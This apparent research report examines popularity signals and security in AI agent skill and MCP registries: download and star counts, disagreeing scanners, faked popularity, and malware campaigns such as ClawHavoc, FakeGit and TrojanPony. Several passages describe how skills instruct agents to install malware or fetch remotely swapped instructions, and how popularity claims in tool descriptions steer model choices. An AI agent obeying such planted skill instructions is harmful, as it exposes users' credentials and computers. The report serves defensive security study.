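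The bottom half of skills still averaged about 360 downloads each, which is surprisingly high given how little feedback skills received. Of all listings, 77.9% had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.7% had any comments. Bots may account for many of the downloads. Because most listings have no stars, a ranking by stars cannot distinguish between them, as with MCP servers.

Xiong and Zhang then searched the skills for evidence of 12 kinds of privileged action, such as running commands, reading credentials or deleting files. Of the 64,324 skills they could read, 85.1% contained evidence of at least one kind and 25.3% of four or more. Running commands (58.1%) and using the network (57.1%) were the most common.

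These figures measure exposure only roughly. Nearly all the matches came from text patterns, including web addresses and blocks of shell commands. A skill that just links to an online manual could therefore count as using the network, and a match does not mean that an agent would carry out the action.

Of the skills without a star or comment, 84.3% had such evidence, so they were not unusual in this respect. Skills with comments averaged 2.9 kinds of privileged action, compared with 2.3 for those with no feedback, which fits the earlier finding that exposure rises with popularity. Tens of thousands of skills may have considerable access without any visible sign that a user has examined them.

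### Why downloads seemed to predict opposite things

Xiong and Zhang also tested whether downloads predict which skills stay listed. They used a rank-biserial correlation, which is the probability that a random skill that stayed listed had more downloads than a random one that disappeared, minus the probability that it had fewer.

The result was −0.19 in the March data and +0.20 in the June data. The listing that stayed had more downloads in about 40% of such pairs in March and about 60% in June.

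The June listings included older and newer ones, which disappeared at different rates. The figures below for newer listings are the totals minus the figures for older ones.

| Listings on June 22 | Number | Gone by July 14 | Share gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by March 20 | 31,031 | 465 | 1.5% |
| Created later | 34,144 | 1,136 | 3.3% |
| All | 65,175 | 1,601 | 2.5% |

Among the older listings alone, those that disappeared generally had more downloads than those that stayed (the correlation was −0.35). In the full sample, unpopular skills appeared more likely to disappear because newer listings disappeared more than twice as often as older ones and had had less time to collect downloads.

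After adjusting for age, more downloads went with lower odds of staying listed in both groups. An increase of one standard deviation in downloads, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied those odds by 0.81 across all the June listings and by 0.47 among the older ones.

Xiong and Zhang conclude that downloads are not a stable predictor of staying listed. The size of the effect did vary widely, but its change of sign appears to be mostly due to age. After adjusting for age, skills with more downloads were more likely to disappear. The March result is in the same direction, but it is weaker evidence because a later crawl overwrote most of that month's records.

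### Why a missing listing is not proof of malice

A skill can disappear from ClawHub for many reasons. Its owner can delete it or merge it into another skill, which hides the original listing. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that moderators may hide a listing while they investigate a serious warning and restore it if the warning was false. They may also hide a listing over a brand-name dispute. According to Tessl's copy of ClawHub's staff guide, banning a user hides all of that user's skills, and lifting the ban restores them.

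In the June snapshot, 321 listings had no latest version on record. About a quarter of them had disappeared by July, compared with 2.3% of the other listings. Some may have been unfinished uploads, and moderators may have removed the only version of others.

Rotifer, which makes a skill scanner, compared ClawHub's 50 most downloaded skills on two dates a week apart. By the second date, the skills in first and third place, with 311,000 and 170,900 downloads, were no longer available through ClawHub's download interface. Both carried a "Suspicious" label, but Rotifer gives no evidence that either was malicious. A researcher who counted every missing listing as malware would add more than 480,000 downloads to the malware total from these two skills alone.

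### Scanners that look for different things

Scanner verdicts are a more direct measure of safety, but scanners often disagree. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners that ClawHub uses. One relies on a language model. Another uses static analysis, which searches files for suspicious patterns without running them. The third, VirusTotal, combines results from many antivirus programs.

All three scanners had given a verdict on 61,990 skills. At least one flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on the other 23,702. A flag rarely meant that a scanner had identified malware. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and just one "malicious".

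In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement in a May 31 snapshot of 67,453 skills. They compared static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that examines a skill's instructions and declared abilities. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Any two scanners agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

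This overlap understates how much the scanners agree, because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than the others. It flagged 32,856, while static analysis flagged 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434 of those, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of all skills. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how readily each scanner flags skills. That does not explain the disagreement between static analysis and VirusTotal, which flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common.

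*Context Matters* (2026) also found low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. The agreement was often one-sided, which can happen when one scanner flags many more skills than another.

The scanners also look for different kinds of danger. On ClawHub, a language model combines their results with other information to produce an overall verdict. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills with a "suspicious" overall verdict but only 6.8% of the 206 with a "malicious" one. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious group, probably because antivirus programs examine bundled code. A study that relies on SkillSpector would therefore mostly measure exposure, while one that relies on VirusTotal would come closer to measuring malware.

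Users can see conflicting scanner verdicts on a single page. On ClawHub's listing for clawtel-setup, a skill for setting up usage reporting, VirusTotal rated the skill "Suspicious", while OpenClaw's scanner rated it "Benign" with high confidence.

### How accurate the scanners are

To measure accuracy, Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, the reviewers decided that 69 skills raised a concern warranting human review and 111 did not. The table compares the scanners with these judgments. Specificity is the share of acceptable skills that a scanner leaves unflagged.

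| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 81.3% | 67.4% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 95.4% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 84.5% | 50.7% |

Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers judged that about 24% needed review. Their standard was much broader than malice and included privacy and financial concerns, so VirusTotal's low sensitivity does not mean it misses three-quarters of malware. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March, so the rates may differ for newer or recently updated skills.

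Yang and colleagues tested how well six scanners tell malicious skills from benign ones, using 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Other researchers had built many of these skills for testing. ClawHub's own static rules caught 7.4% of the malicious skills and raised no false alarms. Cisco's skill-scanner caught 95.1% when it used the language model Qwen3.6, but it also blocked 17.8% of the benign skills.

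A scanner's results can vary considerably with the language model it uses. SkillSpector caught 68.7% of the malicious skills with Qwen3.6 and 94.2% with GPT-5.4, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 7.0% to 22.2%. Two studies that use the same scanner with different language models could therefore have quite different error rates.

The best overall result came from skill-vetter, a set of instructions that a coding agent follows to review a skill. With Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of benign ones. At those rates, only about 13% of its warnings would be correct in a registry where 1% of skills are malicious. Other scanners do much worse at finding malicious skills. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) found that some missed up to 89% of them.

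Yang's team also examined why scanners flagged benign skills. The most common reason was access to credentials or local data, which accounted for 36% of the warnings they analysed. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because the skill sent its access key to the service that had issued the key.

Human labels are also uncertain. When Yang's team reviewed the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, they agreed on only 95, judging 34 benign and 28 risky or unclear. Counting only those 95 lowers the confirmed rate among the 98,380 skills in Liu's study from 0.16% to 0.10%.

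The download count and the verdict may also refer to different versions of a skill. The count includes downloads of every version, while ClawHub's current moderation verdict is based on the latest one. In the June snapshot, 41.3% of listings had more than one version, so many past downloads may have been of versions the current verdict does not cover.

### How random errors hide a real difference

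Suppose 50 of 1,000 popular skills are malicious, compared with 100 of 1,000 obscure ones. The odds of being malicious are then about half as high for popular skills (odds ratio 0.47). A researcher scans all 2,000 skills with a tool that has 61% sensitivity and 81% specificity, close to the figures for ClawHub's language-model scanner.

| | Malicious | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flags |
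|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 popular skills | 50 | 30.5 | 180.5 | 211 |
| 1,000 obscure skills | 100 | 61 | 171 | 232 |

Popularity has a correlation of −0.095 with being malicious but only −0.025 with being flagged. The odds ratio based on flags is 0.89, with a confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.09, which includes 1. A researcher who looked only at flags could easily conclude that popularity makes no difference to safety.

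If a scanner makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the gap between their flag rates is

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The multiplier here is 0.42, so a true gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 2.1. With the rates that Xiong and Zhang found, the gap would shrink to about 0.9 points for static analysis and 0.5 points for VirusTotal. A near-zero correlation in scanner data is therefore weak evidence that popularity and safety are unrelated.

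A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed gap by the multiplier. This works only if the rates are the same for popular and obscure skills. They may differ because popular skills tend to have more exposure, which scanners often wrongly flag as malicious.

### How removals make popularity look safer

Early removals distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose a registry has 1,000 popular and 1,000 obscure skills, with 50 malicious ones in each group, so popularity is unrelated to malice. If moderators remove most of the popular malicious skills but few of the obscure ones before a researcher scans the registry, popular skills will appear safer in the scan.

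| | Malicious at first | Removed before the scan | Left at the scan | Share malicious at the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 50 | 40 | 10 of 960 | 1.0% |
| Obscure | 50 | 10 | 40 of 990 | 4.0% |

Even with a perfect scanner, the researcher would find an odds ratio of 0.25. That ratio is accurate for someone choosing among the remaining skills on the day of the scan, but it understates the risk to people who installed popular skills earlier. If each of the 40 removed skills had 5,000 downloads, the comparison would leave out 200,000 downloads of malicious skills.

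Moderators could plausibly find popular malicious skills sooner, because any signed-in ClawHub user can report a skill for review and a popular skill has more users who might do so. Heavily downloaded skills tend to disappear, which is consistent with this, but Xiong and Zhang's data do not show why they disappeared.

Warnings can also reduce download counts. ClawHub's search can leave out suspicious skills, so a skill may get fewer downloads after it is flagged. Flagged skills would then be less popular on average, even if popularity had no connection with safety before the flagging.

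To avoid these problems, researchers would need to scan each skill when it first appears, record its downloads over time and keep the record if the skill is removed. Reconstructing that history afterwards has become harder on ClawHub, because the public archive of skill files that Xiong and Zhang copied in March 2026 was inaccessible when they tried to update their copy in June.

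## Fake stars, inflated counts and the malicious extensions they carried

Popularity counts are imprecise even when everyone is honest, and some people fake them. On GitHub, suspected fake stars have mostly promoted what looks like malware. On ClawHub, security researchers twice used fake downloads to push a test skill up the rankings, and strangers then downloaded it. Real attackers seem to have relied more on copying popular extensions than on faking counts, though some may have done both.

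### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) searched records of public GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, including 326 million stars. Its tool, StarScout, looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day and then does nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts starring many of the same repositories, with at least 10 repositories each getting 25 or more stars from the group within 30 days. Sellers of fake stars find it hard to avoid both patterns, because they have to deliver stars quickly and must use either new accounts or reused ones to do it.

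The six million stars and the study's main count of repositories come from different stages of the search. StarScout first found about 6 million suspicious stars in 26,254 repositories. But accounts that sell stars apparently also star well-known projects to look normal, so He and colleagues kept only repositories that had probably run a campaign of their own. Each had to have at least one month in which it gained more than 50 suspicious stars and these made up more than half of its new stars. Suspicious stars also had to make up more than 10% of all its stars. This left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

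Nobody can prove from public data that a star was bought, so He and colleagues tested their detection method, StarScout, indirectly. It found 81% of the 847 repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had already documented. By January 2025, 90% of the 18,617 repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. StarScout is therefore probably reliable for repositories and less so for individual accounts.

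StarScout ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars because vendors usually sell at least that many at a time, so it would miss smaller purchases. The median server in Kraishan's census of MCP servers had one star, which means 40 fake stars would make a server stand out without being flagged.

Fake stars were rare overall but common among newly popular repositories. He and colleagues estimated that fake stars made up no more than 1% of all stars in any month, although the paper's totals imply slightly more for the whole period. In July 2024, the peak month, 3,499 repositories had fake star campaigns, or 17% of those that gained at least 50 stars that month.

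Only the names survive for most of the repositories that have disappeared, and many advertised cracked Adobe software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. He and colleagues infer from the names, and from similar repositories that were still online, that most of the missing repositories were disguised malware, though GitHub may have removed some for breaking copyright. They also read a random sample of 299 repositories that remained online but had neither trended on GitHub nor appeared in a package registry. About 31% contained spam or bait for suspicious downloads. The others were mainly tutorials, AI projects, applications and blockchain projects.

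If the repositories with campaigns in July 2024 disappeared at the same rate as the rest, about 15% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a suspected campaign and later vanished. A sudden rise in stars was a poor sign of safety for people looking for a free copy of Photoshop. Developers choosing software components faced a much smaller risk. Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories had packages in registries such as npm and PyPI. Socket, a security company that worked with He and colleagues, checked two million of its customers' software inventories for components with a history of fake stars. It found such components in 283 inventories, or about one in 7,000.

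He and colleagues also estimated how long the boost from fake stars lasted. Doubling the fake stars in a month was associated with about 5% more genuine stars the next month and 2% more the month after. After those two months, a larger total of fake stars was associated with slightly fewer new genuine stars. By comparison, doubling the genuine stars in a month was associated with 29% more genuine stars the next month.

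These are correlations. For example, an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and struggle to keep users interested. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they bought the stars themselves. The estimate also hardly applies to malware, because it requires several months of data and 84% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days. A boost that fades within two months is a poor investment for a start-up, but it could still help an attacker, who may need only a few days.

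The study's data end in December 2024, but attackers have continued to use fake popularity to promote malware. In June 2026, Check Point Research, part of a security company, described malware that tampers with the clipboard to steal cryptocurrency, though it was not an agent extension. The attacker promoted it through projects on GitHub and SourceForge, another software-hosting site. The projects' high numbers of stars, forks, ratings and downloads probably came from networks of fake accounts. The attacker also manipulated feedback on VirusTotal, a security site, where some of the malware's files had favourable votes and "safe" comments.

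### Inflated downloads on npm

Publishers can inflate download counts without buying anything. *Download pumping*, a 2026 report by the security company Tenable, describes a malicious npm package called ambar-src. Its publishers first released 428 harmless versions in two hours. Mirrors and security scanners download new versions automatically, so the package had more than 30,000 downloads by the time the publishers added malicious code three days later. They released 724 versions altogether, and the count reached about 50,000.

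Tenable repeated the process with three test packages, which got between 136 and 158 downloads per version from automated systems. At the lower rate, 724 versions would get about 98,000 downloads, nearly twice as many as ambar-src had. Automated traffic could account for all 50,000 of ambar-src's downloads, so the count is not evidence that any developer installed it.

The test package whose install script changed in every version got the most downloads. Tenable had expected this, because malware often runs from install scripts and scanners check them more closely. There was only one package of each kind, so the difference could be chance, but if it is real, a package can gain downloads by looking suspicious.

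Repeated automated requests for a single package also inflate its download count. Tenable added 17,000 downloads to a test package in about an hour with an ordinary laptop. In 2021, the developer Andy Richardson added nearly a million downloads to an unused package in a week. The same method can inflate the download counts of MCP servers on npm.

These results also make it harder to judge how much harm a malicious package did. Arghire reported 40,000 downloads for an npm campaign that lasted about three years, and ambar-src got more than that within days, perhaps entirely from bots. Without knowing who downloaded the packages, we can't usefully estimate the number of victims from either total.

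### Fake downloads on ClawHub

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill with a harmless backdoor on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub. The registry did not limit repeat downloads or check who made them, so he could raise the skill's count to over 4,000 with automated requests. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

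The original account comes from O'Reilly himself, in posts on X and messages to The Stack, a technology news site. The Stack doesn't say how many downloads were genuine, so "seven countries" could mean seven people or several hundred. The demonstration does show that anyone could fake the count with almost no effort.

By March, ClawHub had made its download count harder to inflate by limiting how many requests a user or internet address could make and ignoring repeat downloads within the same hour. But according to Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, the developers had accidentally left a second route to the counter open to the public, and it had no checks.

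Silverfort, an identity-security company, used this opening to request more than 20,000 downloads for its own skill, which connected OpenClaw to Outlook email and calendars. Within minutes, the skill was first in its category. Whenever an agent ran the skill, a script sent the user's name and the computer's network name to Silverfort. The company recorded about 3,900 executions in six days, from more than 50 cities and several public companies.

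The 3,900 executions show that the code ran, but not how many people ran it. Someone whose agent ran the skill ten times a day would account for 60 of them. Silverfort could have estimated the number of users from the names it collected, but it published only the number of executions.

Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, and the agent chose the one with the inflated download count. The agent's stated reason was that this skill had the highest search score, which at the time depended partly on downloads. Silverfort ran only one trial and did not test whether the agent would choose the same skill if it had fewer downloads.

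Silverfort reported the flaw to the OpenClaw security team on March 16, 2026. Within 24 hours, the developers closed the unprotected route, which made the existing limits effective. An attacker with many accounts or internet addresses could still inflate a count, but it would take more effort.

Silverfort does not mention whether ClawHub corrected any counts that other people had inflated before the fix. If it did not, any fake downloads from earlier months were still in the totals when Xiong and Zhang took their first snapshot on March 20, a few days after the fix. The same problem affects *SkillProbe*, which chose its 2,500 skills by download rank that month.

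Both demonstrations used harmless skills, but Li and colleagues describe real attackers who inflated downloads and ratings on ClawHub. The best-documented attacks, however, gained visibility mainly in other ways.

### Copied projects and borrowed names

ClawHavoc is Koi Security's name for an early malware campaign on ClawHub. Koi's disclosure listed 341 malicious skills, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Some skills in the campaign instructed the agent to install malware disguised as a prerequisite.

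Other companies soon published different totals. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from a single publisher, "hightower6eu", and the number was still growing. Unit 42 also cites the security company Bitdefender, which reported in early February that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed carried malicious payloads.

These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together or read as a trend. Koi counted the skills in its disclosure, VirusTotal counted one account's uploads, and many skills may appear in both totals. Bitdefender's 17% is a share of the skills it analysed in the registry's first weeks. *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed less than 1% of skills as malicious in April, when the registry was much larger. The difference could be due to removals, rapid growth or a stricter definition of "malicious".

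These totals don't measure popularity. A publisher with hundreds of plausible listings has hundreds of chances to appear in someone's search, even if each listing has few downloads. An attacker can therefore gain visibility by publishing many listings, without faking any counts.

A larger operation, FakeGit, used GitHub itself. Island, which makes a web browser for businesses, reported in July 2026 that it had found about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 were disguised as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April. The operators copied existing projects, created profiles that resembled real developers' and offered ZIP files containing SmartLoader. SmartLoader gives the attacker lasting access to a computer and installs StealC, which steals passwords and other data.

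Two other research groups noticed this method before Island did. According to The Hacker News (2026), Straiker and Derp.ca had reported earlier in the year that fake MCP servers were spreading the same two programs.

Public registries and catalogues listed the fake skills and servers more than 600 times. Some of these sites may have copied the entries automatically. A user who found the same project on GitHub and in two registries could mistake this for independent confirmation, although all three pages led to the same malicious files. An AI agent could also find the repositories while searching for a new ability. Island calls this "AgentBaiting".

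Island measured more than 14 million downloads for FakeGit as a whole, an average of about 1,800 per repository. The fake skills and servers made up roughly a tenth of the repositories, but their share of the downloads could have been much larger or smaller. Downloading a ZIP file also doesn't infect a computer unless someone runs what is inside.

The evidence that FakeGit used fake stars is weaker. Hive Pro's *When Your AI Agent Hands You the Malware*, a security advisory about Island's findings, says the operators faked star and fork counts. Island's own summary of their methods mentions copied projects, imitation profiles, convincing documentation and malicious ZIP files, but not stars.

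TrojanPony, which AIR Security reported on November 26, 2026, is the clearest case so far of attackers copying popular skills and possibly faking popularity too. In July, the attackers began publishing "improved" versions of well-known skills such as ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies did the same job as the originals, but on Windows they also installed MopsStealer, a program that can download further tools for stealing passwords.

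Faisal (2026), in *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills*, reports that five of the attackers' repositories reached GitHub's trending page, with 2,482 stars between them. One rose from 175 to 567 stars in a week. AIR suspects that the attackers bought many of the stars or used stolen accounts, but has not confirmed it. Genuine projects can also gain 400 stars in a week, so the increase alone is weak evidence of fake stars. Confirming this would require checking whether the accounts that starred the repositories behave like those StarScout detects. He and colleagues found that only 78 of their 18,617 repositories with fake stars reached the trending page, so it would be unusual for five of the attackers' repositories to do so.

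The 2,482 stars may not have been for skills. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attackers began using fake AI desktop apps in November, and bots boosted these apps. If most of the stars were for the apps, they are not evidence that anyone faked the popularity of an agent extension.

AIR also counted 487 affected repositories, but these were not 487 separate traps. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), gives the breakdown.

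| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Hijacked repositories of a legitimate developer | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

ThreatRoundup says 50 bots had forked the fake game, which would explain nearly all of the 51 repositories in that row. The 413 forks show that copies of a malicious skill can remain available after the original account is gone. The fork count does not measure installations, and the number of infected computers is unknown.

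The attackers hijacked 20 projects by one developer, using a stolen access token to add malware to them. One of these projects, learning-cmake, had 3,300 stars, more than the five suspicious repositories combined. These stars were presumably genuine, so a tool that looks for fake stars would not have flagged the project.

Security labels did not help either. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that on November 29, three days after AIR's warning, skills.sh still listed a fake copy of ponytail with a pass from each of three scanners. Faisal explains that the scanners check a skill's written instructions but not the executable files in its folder, and the malware was in those files.

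### Harmful changes after the installs

An attacker can also publish something harmless, let it gain users and then change it. In August 2026, Zenity (2026), a security company that focuses on AI agents, reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. Some were on skills.sh, where attackers had copied real skills and published them under similar names. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers waited for downloads to build up before changing the copies to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* also reports that the attackers added the malicious code after copying the skills.

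One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity stresses that this is a count of downloads, not victims. One person may account for several installs, and some people may have installed a harmless version and never received the later code. A better estimate would count everyone who installed a malicious version or whose earlier copy was updated to one.

This case involved both copying and a later change. The copied names probably brought the first users, whose installs raised the count and could then reassure others. So Zenity's figure doesn't show how many people chose the skills because they were popular.

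In June 2026, AIR, the company that later reported TrojanPony, demonstrated a way to change a skill's behaviour without updating the skill. As *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains, AIR built a harmless-looking skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. AIR got the skill into popular marketplaces and advertised it. After the skill had passed the checks, AIR changed the content at the address.

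The skill's own files can stay the same throughout such an attack, so a later scan of them would find nothing new, and the skill's popularity counts would not reveal the change either. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that, for this reason, Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside content. Real attackers had been using the same method for months.

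The Next Web reports that the test skill reached 26,000 agents, a figure that appears to come from AIR. Hoppe, a developer who does not work for AIR, used public GitHub records, including the proposal to add the skill, the review and the file, to retrace how it got into the repository. Such records can't confirm how many agents ran it.

AIR gained attention through advertising and by appearing in places people already used. On a site that shows stars for the whole repository, a skill added to an established repository looks popular on its first day without any fake stars.

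### Seven cases without a comparison group

The reports measure popularity and reach in such different units that ranking the cases by harm is impossible.

| Case | Original source | Main route to users | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January demonstration | O'Reilly | Fake downloads | Downloads in seven countries |
| March demonstration | Silverfort | Fake downloads | About 3,900 executions |
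| ClawHavoc | Koi | Plausible listings in large numbers | 341 skills |
| FakeGit | Island | Copied projects | 14 million downloads for the whole operation, not only its fake extensions |
| Cloned skills | Zenity | Copied names, then a harmful change | 1.7 million installs |
| Test skill | AIR | Advertising and placement, then a harmful change | 26,000 agents |
| TrojanPony | AIR | Copied skills, possibly fake stars | 487 repositories |

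The cases also cannot establish whether popular extensions are more dangerous than obscure ones, because that depends on how many obscure ones are malicious. In a registry with 1,000 popular skills and 9,000 obscure ones, 10 of the popular skills might be malicious and make the news. If 30 of the obscure skills are also malicious, popular skills are three times as risky as obscure ones. If 300 are, popular skills are less than a third as risky.

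Nobody knows how many of the 3,900 executions of Silverfort's skill resulted from its inflated download count, because Silverfort did not publish an equivalent skill without fake downloads. Many OpenClaw users may simply have wanted an Outlook skill. To measure the effect, researchers could publish several similar harmless skills, inflate the download counts of a randomly chosen half and compare how many users each half attracts.

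As with browser extensions, the reported cases are the striking ones, and some attackers who successfully faked their counts may have escaped notice. Most of the original reports come from companies that sell security products. Silverfort's report promotes a plugin that checks skills, and Zenity announced its findings together with a free scanning service. Selling these products gives the companies a reason to publish the most alarming measure of reach, though it doesn't make their findings false.

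He and colleagues found that repositories with suspected fake star campaigns disappeared from GitHub about 18 times as often as other repositories with at least 50 stars. A burst of stars from accounts that do little else is therefore a useful warning sign, even though some legitimate AI and blockchain projects apparently buy stars too.

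## Experiments on whether people and AI agents follow popularity

Faked stars and downloads matter only if someone acts on them. In field experiments, small increases in either had no detectable effect on how many developers downloaded a package. AI models do respond to claims of popularity, but no published experiment appears to have varied real star or download counts while an agent chose an extension.

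### Extra stars and downloads for Python packages

Shen and colleagues ran two field experiments in 2023. The first covered 622 Python packages that had a public GitHub repository and had first appeared on PyPI in the last week of April. New packages have no track record, so a star count should matter most for them. The researchers randomly chose 100 packages and asked people they knew to star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of those packages. The median repository started with no stars. Stars from acquaintances alone raised the median by 20, and adding bought stars brought the increase to 69.

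The main outcome was downloads from PyPI, excluding known bots. A month later, neither group's downloads differed detectably from those of the 522 packages without added stars. Four later checks, up to October, gave the same result. The added stars also had no detectable effect on genuine stars, forks, reported issues or code contributions.

The second experiment used 23,965 packages of any age that had at least five human downloads. In early June, a script downloaded 4,823 of them 100 times each, which raised their median total from about 20 to about 100. These packages did not continue to pull away from the rest, as they should have if higher counts attracted people. The gap between the two medians was 75 downloads after one month and stayed between 72 and 75 for four months. The estimated daily change in the gap was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.1 downloads. Even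 the upper limit would add only about 15 downloads over the 145 days.

The averages are much less certain. The gap between them grew by an estimated 849 downloads a day, but the interval runs from −2,513 to 4,211. At the upper limit, each treated package would have gained about 611,000 downloads on average. The interval is wide because a few very popular packages dominate the average.

The median has a different weakness. It would hardly have moved if the extra downloads had made one package in twenty popular and left the others unchanged. Such an effect could still help an attacker who publishes hundreds of skills and may need only one to become popular.

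Shen and colleagues also analysed ordinary download records and found that human downloads predicted later human downloads. The experiment suggests that this was not simply because people copied each other. A popular blog post, for example, could raise a package's downloads for weeks without any reader looking at the count.

Both experiments used small manipulations, partly for ethical reasons. GitHub also seems to have removed the bought stars, since the median star count in the group that received them later fell from about 70 to 22. With only 25 packages in that group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Most GitHub users in the earlier survey said they considered stars, which is compatible with the null result if 69 stars are too few to influence them.

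The download experiment is also limited because PyPI's package pages did not show download counts in 2023, so developers had to look them up elsewhere. Many people who considered these packages probably never saw the number that the script had raised. ClawHub and skills.sh, by contrast, show the counts beside each skill.

### Visible counts in Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) found that visible download counts can strongly affect what people choose. In the experiment, called Music Lab, 14,341 participants, many of them teenagers, visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw no download counts. The site randomly placed the others in one of eight "worlds", where they saw only the download counts from their own world. All counts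 started at zero, so the same song could become popular in one world and not in another.

Downloads were more unequal in every world with counts than in the world without them, and a song's success varied more from world to world. Success still depended partly on quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity among participants who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

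These effects were stronger in the second of two experiments, which listed songs by number of downloads, than in the first, which showed them in a grid in random order. Ranking probably explains much of the difference, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. The second experiment ran after the first, and the share of female participants rose from 36% to 74%.

Counts mostly affected which songs people downloaded, not how many. In the first experiment, participants who saw counts downloaded 1.2 songs on average and the others 1.1. In the second, the averages were 1.4 and 1.5. Music Lab participants saw all 48 songs and had little other information to help them choose. But a developer who reaches an obscure package's GitHub page may already have a specific need for it and may not be comparing it with other packages.

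False popularity counts can also influence what people choose. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking and showed the false version to new participants. The study had 12,207 participants in total. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the best songs eventually recovered.

A false lead in popularity does not always last. *The marginal majority effect* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 3,500 people answered questions of taste, such as which of two artworks they preferred. The less attractive option started with a false lead of about 110 answers to 10. According to the paper's model, this lead could not have become permanent on any of the seven questions.

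People may also be less easily influenced on technical subjects. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on a discussion site with more than 100,000 comments, where a single false upvote made further upvotes more likely. Shen and colleagues note that posts about information technology did not show this effect.

In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data, separating people's decision to try a song from their decision to download it afterwards. They concluded that other people's choices affected only the decision to try a song, and that people relied on their own judgment once they had heard it.

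A listener who tries a bad song loses only a few minutes. But a malicious skill can steal an access key the first time it runs, so a high count can do harm just by leading people to try it.

### Why inflated skills still found users

Shen's results are evidence that a slightly higher download or star count does little by itself. Shen and colleagues added 100 downloads or a few dozen stars and deliberately kept the numbers too low to affect rankings, so they did not test the effect of a place at the top of a list. In the demonstrations by O'Reilly and Silverfort, people did install skills with fake download counts, but O'Reilly and Silverfort had added thousands of downloads and put each skill at the top of a ClawHub ranking. The two sets of results therefore do not necessarily conflict.

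The products also differed. Silverfort designed its skill to meet a common need, access to email and calendars. Shen and colleagues randomly selected little-known packages, some of which may have been useless to anyone else, and extra stars can't create demand for a package nobody needs.

Popularity may influence people who install skills more than developers who add packages to their own programs. The elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that Shen and colleagues refer to, holds that people rely on cues such as popularity when they lack the motivation or ability to judge something directly. Developers have a reason to check a package because a bad choice can break their program, while many people who install a skill cannot read its code. The theory therefore predicts this difference, but no experiment has tested it by showing both groups the same manipulated counts.

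Finally, the demonstrations had no control group, so they may not conflict with Shen's results at all.

### Popularity claims in tool descriptions

Experiments on AI agents have mostly varied the wording of tool descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that did the same thing, one with its original description and the other with an extra sentence added to the description. They ran each of 258 requests twice, once with each tool listed first, and counted how often the model used each tool correctly.

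Numerical claims had a modest effect on GPT-4.1. It used a tool described as "Trusted by over 10,000 users worldwide" in 56.8% of trials and the plain version in 45.3%, a ratio of 1.25. The model could call both tools, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. For claims about GitHub stars, the ratio was between 1.11 and 1.18. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, barely reacted to either type of claim.

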